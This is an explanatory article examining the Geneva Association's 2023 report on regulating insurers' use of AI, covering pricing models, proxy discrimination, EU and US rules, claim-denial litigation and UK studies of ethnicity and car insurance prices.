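# The Geneva Association's 2023 report on regulating AI in insurance

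## The report and the insurance practices it deals with

*Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* is a 2023 Geneva Association report by Dennis Noordhoek about how governments should regulate insurers' use of artificial intelligence (AI). The Geneva Association is a research and discussion body for the heads of insurance companies. Noordhoek compares the rules in seven jurisdictions. He concludes that existing insurance law can be used to manage the risks that AI brings to insurance, while AI laws that cover every industry could hold back innovation.

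The members of the Geneva Association are the chief executives of insurers and of reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, so the report comes from the industry whose regulation it discusses. The Geneva Association (2023) said when it announced the report on 14 September that its members managed 21 trillion US dollars in assets and protected 2.6 billion people. Noordhoek, the association's director of public policy and regulation, wrote the report for regulators and policymakers, several of whom were drafting AI rules at the time. Generative AI, which produces text or images on request, had just made their work more urgent.

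*Promoting Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Insurance*, by Benno Keller, was a forerunner of the report and appears in its references (Geneva Association, 2023). It dealt with ethical guidelines for AI. When Asia Insurance Post presented it in 2020, it already noted that insurance, privacy and anti-discrimination laws apply to insurers whether or not they use AI.

### How Noordhoek put the report together

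Noordhoek read the existing literature, reviewed laws and interviewed people in the field. In the acknowledgements he thanks insurers, trade bodies and public authorities: the EU's European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and an insurance commissioner from Maryland. He also thanks one consumer advocate, Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice, a US consumer group. The association's policy working group reviewed the text.

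This method is a reasonable way to find out which rules apply to a pricing model in Singapore, or what insurers and their supervisors worry about, but it provides only weak evidence that cross-sector laws (one set of AI rules for all industries) hinder innovation. To establish that, a researcher would need something like a count of the AI tools that insurers launched or dropped before and after such a law, compared with insurers elsewhere. Nobody could have collected those numbers for the most important case in September 2023, because the EU had not yet adopted its AI Act. Interviewees could only say what they expected, and many of them worked for companies that would have to pay to comply.

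Harm to customers raises a similar problem. Legal texts and interviews cannot show whether an insurer's model leads to higher prices for one ethnic group than another, since that requires comparing actual prices. The report names only one consumer advocate in its acknowledgements and was reviewed within the association, so it probably gives less attention to the harms of too little regulation than to the harms of too much. An industry body can still be right about its own industry, and insurers probably know better than most people where a rule would cause trouble.

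### Risk pooling, underwriting and fair prices

Insurance works by pooling risks. Suppose that 10,000 households each face a 1-in-500 chance per year of a fire that costs 200,000 euros. An average year brings 20 fires and 4 million euros of losses, or 400 euros per household. That average is a decent guide to the pool's losses, though not to a single household's, which will be either nothing or 200,000 euros. If the fires are independent, the standard deviation of their number is about 4.5, or 22% of the average. In a pool of a million households, it would be only about 2% of the average. The insurer can therefore charge each household 400 euros plus expenses and a margin, and be fairly confident of paying the claims.

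In practice households differ in risk, so insurers use underwriting, which means assessing an applicant's risk, deciding whether to insure it, and setting the terms and price. They base premiums on rating factors, characteristics such as age or address. Suppose half of the 10,000 houses are timber and catch fire at a rate of 3 in 1,000, while the other half are brick and catch fire at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The average is still 1 in 500, but the expected loss is 600 euros for a timber house and 200 for a brick one, so brick owners overpay at a flat price of 400. A rival that asks about building materials can offer them a premium of 250 euros and take them all, leaving the original insurer to collect 400 euros each from customers who cost it an average of 600. Economists call this problem adverse selection. It gives insurers a constant reason to look for new rating factors, which is a large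 part of AI's appeal to them.

Actuarial fairness is the principle that customers who bring the same risk pay the same price. In the example, that means roughly 600 euros for timber and 200 for brick. Under this principle, insurers don't consider whether people can afford the premium or had any choice about the risk. Legislators sometimes overrule it for such reasons. Since December 2012, EU law has barred insurers from charging women and men different premiums on new policies, even where their claims differ. Sex is a protected characteristic here, meaning that the law forbids or limits treating people differently because of it.

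### Generalised linear models and machine learning

Actuaries were using statistics for all this long before AI. Their standard tool is the generalised linear model (GLM). In the version common in car and home insurance, the expected cost μ of a customer follows the equation

ln μ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where each x is a rating factor and each β is a number that the actuary estimates from past claims. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product, so the tariff amounts to a base price and one multiplier per factor. With a base of 300 euros, a multiplier of 1.5 for drivers under 25 and one of 1.2 for a city address, a young driver in the city pays 300 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 540 euros. The actuary picks the factors, and a supervisor can read off what each of them does to the price.

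In machine learning, an algorithm works out much more of the structure from the data. The report's references include a paper by L. Guelman on the use of one such method, gradient boosting, in car insurance. Gradient boosting fits a small decision tree to the claims data, measures the errors in its predictions, fits another small tree to those errors and adds it to the first, then repeats the process, often for hundreds of rounds. In the finished model, a city address may matter a lot for young drivers with powerful cars and hardly at all for everyone else, without anyone having specified that combination. Predictions often improve, but there is no longer a single multiplier for a city address that an actuary could defend or a supervisor could question, because the effect of the address on the price depends on everything else about the customer.

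The boundary between generalized linear models (GLMs) and machine learning is unclear. Fitting a GLM is also a way of learning from data, and US regulators have counted GLMs as machine learning in some surveys but not in others.

### From causation to correlation

Noordhoek says AI shifts underwriting from causation to correlation, and uses smoking and diet to explain the change. Smoking damages the lungs and arteries, and a poor diet raises the risk of heart disease, so a life insurer can tell customers why their answers about these habits matter. A machine-learning model can use a factor without any causal explanation. If people who fill in the application form late at night have claimed more in the past, the model will use the time of day as long as it improves the predictions.

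The contrast somewhat oversimplifies the history. A generalized linear model (GLM) also relies on correlations, and US car insurers were using credit scores well before the current wave of AI, without much agreement on why people with poor credit file more claims. The main changes are in how many candidate factors there are and who selects them. An actuary with fifteen factors can consider whether each one makes sense, but nobody does that for several thousand.

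Whether a factor causes risk or only correlates with it still matters to customers. A smoker who quits lowers their risk of illness and, in time, their premium. Someone who starts filling in forms before lunch may get a lower premium, but their risk of illness stays the same. It is also impossible to predict when an unexplained correlation will stop holding.

### Proxy discrimination and the test of a rating factor

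A model that relies on many correlations also makes proxy discrimination easier. Proxy discrimination, which Noordhoek also calls indirect discrimination, is treating a protected group worse through a factor that stands in for the protected characteristic. For example, an insurer may leave ethnic origin out of its model but keep the postcode, which in a segregated city carries much of the same information.

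The way US insurers test their own models for bias shows how much information an address carries. Sixteen states and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, surveyed health insurers. In *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Michael Humphreys (2025), reported that the method insurers cited most often for inferring customers' race combines first name, surname and location. Roughly, census data on the surname give a starting probability for each racial group, and Bayes' rule then adjusts it for the first name and the make-up of the neighbourhood. Since an address helps insurers infer race in these tests, a pricing model can pick up some of the same information from it.

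Of the 84 insurers that answered the question, 63 told regulators that they test algorithmic outcomes for bias, but only 32 use statistical methods to infer protected characteristics. Some of the others may already hold records of race, but an insurer with neither records nor estimates cannot compare outcomes by race.

Claims handling can raise the same issue as pricing. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) describes a class action against the US insurer State Farm. The plaintiffs complained that their claims process was very different from the one a white neighbour went through after similar roof damage. They allege that algorithmic tools led to statistically significant differences between racial groups, but do not accuse anyone at State Farm of racial hostility.

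Plenty of useful rating factors hit one group harder than another, so a ban on all of them would leave insurers with very little to price on. Noordhoek gives a three-part test instead: the use of a factor has to be necessary, appropriate and legitimate. EU equality law uses the same words for indirect discrimination, and the postcode shows how they work there:

- The aim has to be legitimate. Matching the price of car insurance to the risk of theft is a plausible candidate.
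- The factor has to be appropriate, which means that it really serves the aim. A postcode that does not predict theft fails.
- The factor has to be necessary. If the insurer could predict theft just as well by asking whether the car stands in a garage, and this did less damage to the ethnic group in question, the postcode fails again.

An insurer can go through a GLM this way, factor by factor. It is much less clear what to test in a boosted model, because the algorithm can often reconstruct most of a removed input from the others. Necessity is also a matter of degree. The garage question might predict theft almost as well as the postcode, and the three words don't specify how much accuracy an insurer must give up for a fairer factor.

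### How many insurers use AI

In a survey of 93 US health insurers from November 2024 to January 2025, NAIC (2025) found that 84% were using AI or machine learning. The figure rises to 92% when it includes companies that were only planning or exploring its use. Regulators ran similar surveys for other types of insurance, but the results are not directly comparable because the surveys counted different things.

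| Type of insurance | Survey year | Insurers surveyed | Using, planning or exploring AI | GLMs count as AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2021 | 193 | 88% | No |
| Home | 2023 | 194 | 70% | No |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58% | Yes |
| Health | 2025 | 93 | 92% | Yes |

The percentages and the treatment of GLMs come from Humphreys, and the years and sample sizes come from Cole and colleagues. Cole and colleagues give 84% for health in the same column, although that figure covers current use only. Counting GLMs can only raise a percentage, so life insurers were further behind car insurers than the table suggests, at least when regulators surveyed them. The health figure probably reflects more than older statistical methods relabelled as AI, because most health insurers told regulators that they used GLMs in less than a quarter of their business, and the technique they named most often was ensemble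 modelling, the family that includes gradient boosting.

What the insurers do with AI matters more for the argument about regulation. In NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, 76 companies answered for individual policies. Of these, 29 had AI in production to approve prior authorisations, the insurer's consent to a treatment before it takes place, and 4 had it in production to deny them. No health insurer had AI in production to calculate rating factors. This offers limited reassurance, because federal law allows US health insurers to vary premiums for individuals and small employers only by age, tobacco use, location and family size, which leaves little room for AI to find new factors.

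Car and home insurers have more freedom. According to Cole and colleagues, 40% of car insurers and 46% of home insurers were using AI for rating, or planning or exploring it. These figures, from 2021 and 2023, are almost certainly too low by now. Cole and colleagues' figures for life insurance are hard to use because they list 121 companies with current or prospective AI in underwriting, but only 94 with current or prospective AI of any kind.

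Third parties develop many of the models at least partly. Of the 78 health insurers that use AI, the NAIC found that 8 develop it purely in-house, 12 leave it entirely to a third party, and most of the rest combine the two. A supervisor who wants to know how a model works may therefore have to ask a software vendor that holds no insurance licence.

The last broad count of AI use in European insurance is from a 2023 survey. EIOPA's *Report on the Digitalisation of the European Insurance Sector* (2024) found that 50% of respondents used AI in non-life insurance and 24% in life insurance. EIOPA's newer *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) covers 347 insurers in 25 countries. Its main result, according to the law firm DLA Piper in *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), is that 65% already use generative AI and another 23% plan to within three years.

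EIOPA (2025) deliberately restricted the new survey to generative AI, so the change from 50% to 65% should not be read as growth. Most of the companies were also still at the proof-of-concept stage. EIOPA (2026) found that 49% of the insurers had a dedicated AI policy, up from about a quarter in 2023. Nearly two-thirds of the reported uses were internal tools, for example for pulling data out of invoices and medical reports, drafting emails, writing code or assisting underwriters. Europe's most recent official figure therefore covers mostly office software, and only marginally the pricing models that worry Noordhoek's critics.

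## The report's case for relying on existing insurance law, and the case against it

Noordhoek mainly argues that regulators should look at how an insurer treats its customers, whatever tools it uses. Under this technology-neutral approach, an insurer that charges one ethnic group more without good reason breaks the same law whether a clerk, a generalised linear model or a boosted model set the price.

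A law that covers only AI can treat insurers differently even when their customers fare the same. Suppose that two insurers charge identical premiums, one using a GLM and the other a machine-learning model. Only the second has to do extra testing and documentation. It might return to a cruder model or to human underwriters, who may well be less fair. Cross-sector regulation also has to suit hospitals, employers and insurers at once, although a life insurer cannot avoid sorting people by their risk of illness, which would be objectionable if an employer did it. Insurance supervisors already understand the industry, and they can fine a company or withdraw its licence.

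Detailed rules may also go out of date quickly. In *AI supervision of the insurance industry must be ‘balanced and proportionate’* (2025), the Global Federation of Insurance Associations (GFIA) made this objection to draft guidance from the international body of insurance supervisors.

The main text of Noordhoek's report has six recommendations, one more than the executive summary. In substance, he asks regulators to:

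- define AI carefully, so that the rules do not take in ordinary statistical software
- apply existing laws to AI and update them where necessary
- prefer principles-based regulation, which states the required result and leaves the method to the firm
- fit the rules to insurance instead of relying on cross-sector regulation
- focus on customer outcomes when they regulate insurers' use of data
- keep their approaches coherent across jurisdictions.

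When the Geneva Association announced the report, Noordhoek said that the risks "are not new" and that, "accordingly", existing frameworks already capture them. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because legislators can leave an old risk unaddressed for decades. EU equality law has some long-standing gaps of this kind.

### Are the risks new?

Bias and exclusion in insurance are older than AI. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance: New Rags for an Old Man?* (2022) cites research from 2006 on fairness and equality in insurance classification. But Noordhoek weakens his claim by granting that AI can spread errors faster and further, leave gaps in management control, and make the three-part test for rating factors impossible to apply when there are thousands of variables.

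The first of these matters because a hundred human underwriters make different mistakes, which partly cancel out across their customers, while a single model repeats its mistake for every similar applicant. If several insurers buy the model from the same vendor, an applicant can't avoid the mistake by switching between them.

Gaps in control arise when managers approve a model that none of them understands. The usual remedy is to have a person review its decisions. This can catch an obvious error in a single case, such as a bungalow priced as a block of flats, but it is much less useful against discrimination. A reviewer who sees a premium of 600 euros in one file can't tell that a whole group is paying too much, because finding that out requires comparing thousands of files.

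Noordhoek's third concession is the most damaging to his argument. If a model has 2,000 candidate variables and none has any real connection with claims, about 100 will still look predictive by chance at the usual 5% significance level. The variables also form almost 2 million pairs, any of which might jointly be a proxy for ethnic origin. Nobody can show that each variable and combination is necessary, appropriate and legitimate. So although existing law formally covers the risk, the insurer can't check whether it is complying.

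One reply is that an insurer should not use a factor that puts a protected group at a disadvantage unless it can justify doing so. Read strictly, existing law might then rule out some complex pricing models altogether, which Noordhoek does not want. His alternative is to test the model's results instead of its inputs, but that requires data on protected groups, which many insurers do not have.

AI also produces distinctions that are new in kind, or at least in scale, and that anti-discrimination law was never designed for. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) gives browser type and house number as examples. Neither is a protected characteristic, so an insurer could charge more based on either without necessarily breaking discrimination law, even if this reinforced social inequality.

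### What the EU laws in the report cover

Noordhoek gives a table of existing rules that apply to insurers' use of AI. For the EU, it includes the equality directives, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Insurance Distribution Directive and Solvency II, the law on insurers' capital and governance. All four are relevant, but they cover less than the table might suggest.

The EU's equality directives protect different characteristics in different areas. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers racial and ethnic origin in access to goods and services, which includes insurance. A 2004 directive does the same for sex and is the source of the ban on charging women and men different premiums. A third directive covers age, disability, religion or belief, and sexual orientation, but only in employment. In 2023, therefore, no EU equality directive protected people buying insurance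 from discrimination on those four grounds. The European Commission had proposed one in 2008, but member states had still not agreed to it.

National law fills part of the gap. Germany's equal treatment act, for example, covers age, disability, religion and sexual identity in private insurance, but allows different treatment if the insurer bases it on recognised principles of risk calculation. A customer's protection therefore depends on the country. This weakens Noordhoek's claim that existing rules already capture the risks, but it does little to support the AI Act, which also adds no protected characteristics to the equality directives. Amending equality law would be a more direct remedy.

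Article 22 of the GDPR is the rule in the table that deals most directly with automated decisions. As it stood in 2023, people had a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it had legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right did not apply where the decision was necessary for a contract, where national or EU law authorised it, or where the person gave explicit consent. An insurer relying on the contract or consent exception had to let the customer obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

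Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an insurer can fall outside it if an employee has a real part in the decision, which is hard for outsiders to tell. In December 2023, after Noordhoek's report came out, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exception in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that the agency's score could itself be an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to an insurer that buys risk scores from a vendor. Even so, Article 22 gives individuals a procedure but doesn't set a standard for how prices should compare between groups.

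Countries can also loosen the rule for insurance. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, cites section 37 of Germany's data protection act. An insurer may decide a claim automatically under that section if it grants the customer's request in full, or if it applies binding fee rules for medical treatment and offers human review of any amount it does not pay. This is sensible for claims such as dental bills, but it does little for an applicant whom a model has refused.

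The table cites the wrong article for the product oversight rules in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/97 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the Insurance Distribution Directive. Noordhoek cites Article 24, but the rules are in Article 25, which requires an insurer to have an approval process for each product before it goes on sale and to identify a target market for it. Article 24 covers cross-selling, including whether customers can buy a product separately from the package it comes in, and allows EIOPA to write guidelines on the practice.

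The wrong number only slightly weakens Noordhoek's argument, since the duty exists. The more important problem is that Article 25 is about products and markets. An insurer can establish that a car policy suits young urban drivers without checking whether its pricing model charges some of them more because of their ethnic origin. A supervisor could try to bring such a case under the directive's general principle that insurers must act fairly and in customers' best interests, but it doesn't specify what an insurer must test or how large a gap is acceptable.

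Solvency II requires insurers to have sound governance, manage their risks and stay responsible for work they outsource, including when they use AI. The directive's detailed standards for models, however, apply to those used to calculate how much capital an insurer must hold. Article 21 also stops member states from requiring prior approval of premium scales. EU supervisors usually see a pricing model only if they ask for it, whereas some US states require insurers to file their rates.

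Existing laws also conflict with each other. *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), a Dutch paper on the tension between anti-discrimination and data protection law, uses recruitment as an example. To test whether an AI system disadvantages an ethnic group, an employer needs to know the ethnicity of its applicants and hires, but the GDPR treats ethnic origin as sensitive data and restricts its use. Insurers have the same problem, because data protection law makes it difficult to detect the indirect discrimination that anti-discrimination law forbids.

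### Can customers get bad decisions reversed?

Noordhoek also relies on the idea that insurance decisions are reversible, because customers can seek redress for wrong ones. The best figures on how often this happens come from US health insurance. These figures cover claims, while Noordhoek's report is mainly about underwriting, and they don't separate decisions made with AI from other decisions.

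KFF, a US health policy research organisation, analysed 425 million claims to 175 insurers on the public insurance marketplaces in 2023. Customers appealed against about 1% of the refusals of in-network claims, which are those from providers that have a contract with the insurer. Insurers upheld 56% of the refusals that customers appealed. Becker's reports in *10 ACA insurers with the highest claim denial rates* that insurers refused just under one in five in-network claims in 2024, about the same as in 2023. For every 100,000 in-network claims, insurers refused a little under 20,000, and customers appealed against about 200 of those refusals and won fewer than 90 of the appeals.

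The 44% figure may not hold for all refusals, because people probably appeal when they have a good case or a large bill. Many of the other refusals had simple administrative causes, and only 6% of them in 2023 depended on whether treatment was medically necessary, the kind of judgement an algorithm might get badly wrong. But appeals correct less than half a percent of refusals, so a supervisor can't assume that complaints will expose a faulty model.

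The best-known lawsuit over algorithmic refusals is *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which relatives and patients brought in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. It concerns nH Predict, an algorithm used in decisions on care after a hospital stay. The patients were in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. At the time, Payerchin reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the class could include thousands of people in 21 states. UnitedHealth has said the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

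Zachary (2026), in *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*, recounts the plaintiffs' allegation that over 90% of appealed claim denials were reversed. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, notes that people on social media have turned this into a claim that the AI has a 90% error rate. These are very different measures, because the reversal rate covers only the denials that patients appealed. If patients appeal 10 of 1,000 denials and win 9 times, the reversal rate is 90%, but it is still unknown how many of the other 990 denials were wrong.

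No court has decided whether UnitedHealth did what the plaintiffs allege. The case has survived a major challenge, according to Potter. Zachary reports that in March 2026, more than two years after the suit began, a judge ordered the company to hand over documents about the algorithm. A lawsuit can get money back for a patient who needed a month of nursing care in 2023, but it can't provide that care in time.

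An underwriting mistake is harder to challenge than a refused claim, which the customer knows about and can contest under a contract. Someone who gets a high quote usually can't tell whether it is wrong, and often can't appeal it. They can try another insurer, which takes ten minutes on a comparison site. That works well if only one company has made the mistake, but badly if its competitors use the same data or the same vendor. And if a household goes uninsured because of a faulty quote and then has a fire, correcting the model afterwards won't cover its losses.

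### Rules on rating factors or on outcomes

If complaints don't reveal a faulty model, someone has to look for the fault. Legislators can restrict the model's inputs, or they can require the insurer or a supervisor to check its outputs. Noordhoek prefers to focus on outcomes. A ban on a rating factor is easy to understand and enforce, but a boosted model can often approximate the banned factor from other data, and the ban may also remove information that predicts claims.

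Outcome testing compares results, such as prices or refusals, between groups. In an invented example, group A pays an average premium of 500 euros and has expected claims of 400, while group B pays 600 and has expected claims of 440. B's premium is 20% higher than A's, but its expected claims are only 10% higher. At A's rate of 1.25 euros per euro of expected claims, B would pay 550 euros, so it pays 50 euros, or about 9%, more than the difference in expected claims accounts for.

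Even this simple test depends on assumptions. If the insurer's costs other than claims are the same for every customer, A's premium consists of 400 euros for claims and 100 for other costs. B should then pay 540 euros, and the unexplained part grows to 60 euros, or 11%. The expected claims could also be wrong, since they come from the insurer's own model. If B's true expected claims are 420 euros and the model overestimates them by 20, the fair price at A's rate is 525 euros and the real excess is 75. The test misses a third of that excess because the model's bias affects both the price and the estimate used to check it.

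A supervisor can use an unexplained gap to decide where to ask questions, but the gap doesn't prove ethnic or other discrimination. Perhaps B contains more customers who renew without shopping around, and the insurer charges all such customers more.

### Ethnicity and car insurance prices in the UK

The UK has already had this argument over actual car insurance prices. In March 2022 Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice, published two pieces of research. The first used the budgets of 18,000 people who had come to the charity for help with debt in 2021. Among them, people of colour paid an average of £250 a year more than white people, and the gap remained after the charity controlled for gender, age and income.

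For the second, researchers posed as customers and collected 649 quotes, using six invented customer profiles in eight postcodes and keeping most details, such as job and claims history, the same. Quotes were at least £280 higher in postcodes where people of colour made up more than half the population. The charity called the difference an "ethnicity penalty" and said that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not explain it. White residents of those postcodes also paid it.

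James Dalton of the Association of British Insurers replied that insurers never use ethnicity to set prices, and that two people in the same postcode who differ only in ethnicity pay the same. In The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*, Dalton also pointed out that Citizens Advice had called its own research exploratory. His point about postcodes is true but doesn't address the charity's legal argument, which Hann, Lynn and colleagues (2023) set out in *Discriminatory Pricing*. They argue that under the UK's Equality Act, such prices may be indirect discrimination unless insurers can show that they are a proportionate means to a legitimate aim.

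Hann and colleagues repeated the first part of the study with 15,000 debt clients from 2022 and again found a gap of about £250. Their regression explained only about 20% of the variation in what people paid. It included no data on the car, the driver's record or, most importantly, claims. Eight postcodes are also very few for separating the effect of ethnicity from other local factors. *Driving up costs*, a later University of Bristol study of 2024 prices, found that quotes were about 20%, or £180, higher in more ethnically diverse areas, even among areas with broadly comparable crime, collisions and deprivation. It also lacked data on insurers' claims costs.

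The Financial Conduct Authority could get them. Its researchers, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, in *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, used 6.1 million policies from insurers with 57% of the market. Croucher (2025), in *FCA Links Car Insurance 'Ethnicity Penalty' To Claims Rates*, reported the result that December. The data had no information on customers' ethnicity, so the researchers matched postcodes to census areas of 1,000 to 3,000 residents. In simplified form, they estimated

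ln(premium) = a + b · ln(expected claims) + c · (minority share of the area) + other factors

where the other factors included age group, whether the area was urban, the insurer and type of policy, and a term for unobserved features of each area. If c is above zero, people in areas with more minority residents pay more than these factors can explain.

It was small but above zero. In Luton, premiums were almost £300 higher than in a hypothetical all-white area before any adjustment, and £28 higher after it. Barakov and colleagues make this comparison for selected places; the percentages in the last column are calculated from their figures.

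| Place | Minority share | Average premium | Unexplained part | As a share of the explained premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 | 1.1% |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 | 2.5% |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 | 3.2% |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 | 4.7% |

The regulator doesn't know what causes the remaining gap. In the post *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity*, Reynolds, the regulator's interim director of insurance, suggests that insurers may use risk measures, such as motoring convictions, that are not in their expected claims figures. They may also charge more where they are less certain of the risk.

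This is far better evidence than the charity had, but it has the same weakness as the invented example because the expected claims come from the insurers. If their models overestimate claims in minority areas, the regression counts the overcharge as risk. Barakov and colleagues checked for this by comparing expected with actual claims. The average difference in pounds was about the same across most areas and somewhat larger in the tenth of areas with the highest minority share. As a percentage of expected claims, the difference fell as the minority share rose. That makes a large hidden bias unlikely, but they couldn't rerun the regression on actual claims because 53% of those values were missing or zero. The study also covers policies from 2019 to early 2024 and does not separate AI pricing from older methods, so it can't show whether machine learning widens or narrows the gap.

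### What consumer advocates want

Citizens Advice has accepted the main finding, that risk largely explained the differences. Its letter to MPs, quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Citizens Advice on consumer finance follow-up, dated 6 July 2026* (2026), also says it was disappointed when no action followed. It had proposed vouchers to help low-income households pay for car insurance. It is also concerned that AI and more personal pricing could widen the differences, though it has not yet studied this in detail.

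This is an objection to actuarial fairness itself. A perfectly accurate model could still price people out of insurance that the law requires drivers to have. In another letter to the committee, reported by Beyond the Vote (2026), James Daley of the consumer group Fairer Finance made the wider point that insurers are moving away from pooled risk by trying to price each person individually. Outcome testing of the kind in the example would not detect this as a fault, because premiums would follow expected claims exactly. Anyone who considers it a fault would have to address it through subsidies or limits on rating factors.

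The consumer association Which? has asked for such a limit. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), it wants legislation to ban factors unrelated to risk from insurance pricing models. That would stop insurers from charging people more because they are unlikely to switch, while still allowing price differences that reflect risk.

Birnbaum, the US consumer advocate whom Noordhoek thanks in the report, has long argued before US regulators that testing for racial bias is compatible with prices based on cost. He has also criticised rules that ask insurers for governance documents without requiring them to test their results. One method he has recommended is to add race to the model while estimating it, and then leave it out when setting prices. In a GLM, this means estimating

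ln μ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + γz

where z marks membership of a racial group, and then giving every customer the same value of z. If x₁ is a postcode factor that predicts claims only because it stands in for race, γ picks up the effect and β₁ falls to about zero. If the postcode predicts theft among people of the same race too, β₁ stays well above zero and the insurer can keep using it.

Birnbaum and Noordhoek both want regulators to look at outcomes, but they disagree about whether insurers should have to prove anything. Birnbaum's method is harder to apply to a boosted model, which has no single coefficient β₁ to inspect. It also needs data on race or a good estimate of it. British car insurers told the Financial Conduct Authority that they don't collect such data, although the authority's rules already require them to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others.

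## How seven jurisdictions regulated AI in insurance in 2023, and what they have done since

Noordhoek compares the EU, China, the United States, Singapore, the UK, Australia and Japan. The US has two rows in this table because its states regulate insurance separately, and Colorado has gone further than most.

| Jurisdiction | Type of instrument in 2023 | Main rules in September 2023 | Main changes since |
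|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Cross-sector law | AI Act in draft | AI Act in force since August 2024, with duties for high-risk systems still to come |
| China | Cross-sector law | Rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI | Labelling rules for AI-generated content |
| US: Colorado | Insurance-specific law | SB 21-169, with rules for life insurers about to take effect | Rules extended to car and health insurers |
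| US: NAIC | Guidance built on existing law | Principles of 2020 and a draft bulletin | Model Bulletin, now in 24 states and Washington, DC, and a questionnaire for examiners |
| Singapore | Guidance built on existing law | Principles of 2018 and the Veritas toolkit | Draft guidelines on AI risk |
| UK | Existing law alone | Consumer Duty and Equality Act | No new AI rules for insurers |
| Australia | Existing law alone | Anti-discrimination and financial services law | Government dropped its plan for mandatory AI guardrails |
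| Japan | Existing law alone | Insurance and data protection law | Cross-sector AI act without penalties |

### The NAIC's principles and its Model Bulletin

The NAIC cannot make law for the states. In August 2020 it adopted principles that AI in insurance should be fair and ethical, accountable, compliant with the law, transparent, and secure. Fairness here includes avoiding proxy discrimination. The principles aren't binding, and they include no test a commissioner could use to decide whether an insurer had broken them.

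To go further, the NAIC could write a model law or a model bulletin. A model law is a template that each state's legislature has to pass, which takes years and gives every legislature a chance to amend it. A commissioner can issue a bulletin without the legislature, but only to explain how existing law applies. The NAIC chose the bulletin and adopted it in December 2023, three months after Noordhoek's report. The law firm McDermott (2024) explains that insurers must follow existing insurance law, such as the ban on unfair trade practices, even when AI makes or supports the decision. This is very close to what Noordhoek recommends.

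According to ProgramBusiness' *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving ‘Bias’ in Text*, the committee responsible for the bulletin debated whether to delete the word "bias" or replace it with "unfair discrimination" or "statistical bias". The choice of term matters because a model can be free of statistical bias, meaning it predicts each group's claims correctly on average, and still produce much higher prices for one group. The committee kept "bias" so that the states could have the guidance quickly.

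Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written AI programme. Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025) lists what the programme should cover: governance, notice to consumers, risk management and internal controls, vendors, and regulators' inquiries. The bulletin only encourages insurers to test for errors, bias and unfair discrimination, and leaves the method to them. An insurer could therefore have all the documentation while its model refused twice as many applicants from one ethnic group as from another.

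States adopted the bulletin quickly at first. Eight had done so by late March 2024, according to InsureReinsure's *NAIC Model Bulletin on the Use of AI Systems by Insurers Adopted* (2024). A status list from the NAIC (2026) shows that 24 states and Washington, DC, had adopted it by 1 May 2026, but only Hawaii did so after March 2025. Four other states, California, Colorado, New York and Texas, have their own rules or guidance. The remaining 22 states have neither, although general insurance law still applies to AI there.

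New York's July 2024 guidance is much more specific than the bulletin, and shows that guidance built on existing law can be quite demanding. Before an insurer uses AI or outside consumer data in underwriting or pricing, it should check whether this has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. Insurers that hold no data on group membership can estimate it statistically. If there is a disproportionate effect, the insurer needs a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation for it, and has to look for a less discriminatory alternative. These requirements are similar to Noordhoek's three-part test for rating factors.

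### The questionnaire for examiners

The NAIC has since been working on a way to find out what insurers actually do. NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, which used to be called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, is an optional set of questions for state examiners. It has four parts:

- how many AI systems and models the insurer uses, and for what
- how it governs them
- details of its high-risk models
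- the data that goes into the models, including any data on race or ethnicity.

Twelve states, including California, Colorado, Florida and Pennsylvania, began piloting it with insurers in March 2026. According to working group papers from the NAIC (2026), the pilot was due to run through September, with a vote on the final version at the national meeting in November.

PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* notes that the supplement is not a certification, rating system or new law. Examiners can ask how an insurer tested a model and whether the testers were independent of the developers, but the supplement doesn't limit how far prices or refusals may differ between groups. Insurers also set their own criteria for which models are high-risk, so an insurer that classed its pricing model as moderate could leave it out of the part on high-risk models, unless the examiner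 noticed it in the model inventory and asked. After the pilot, NAIC staff made the request for that inventory explicit, according to a summary of changes to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*.

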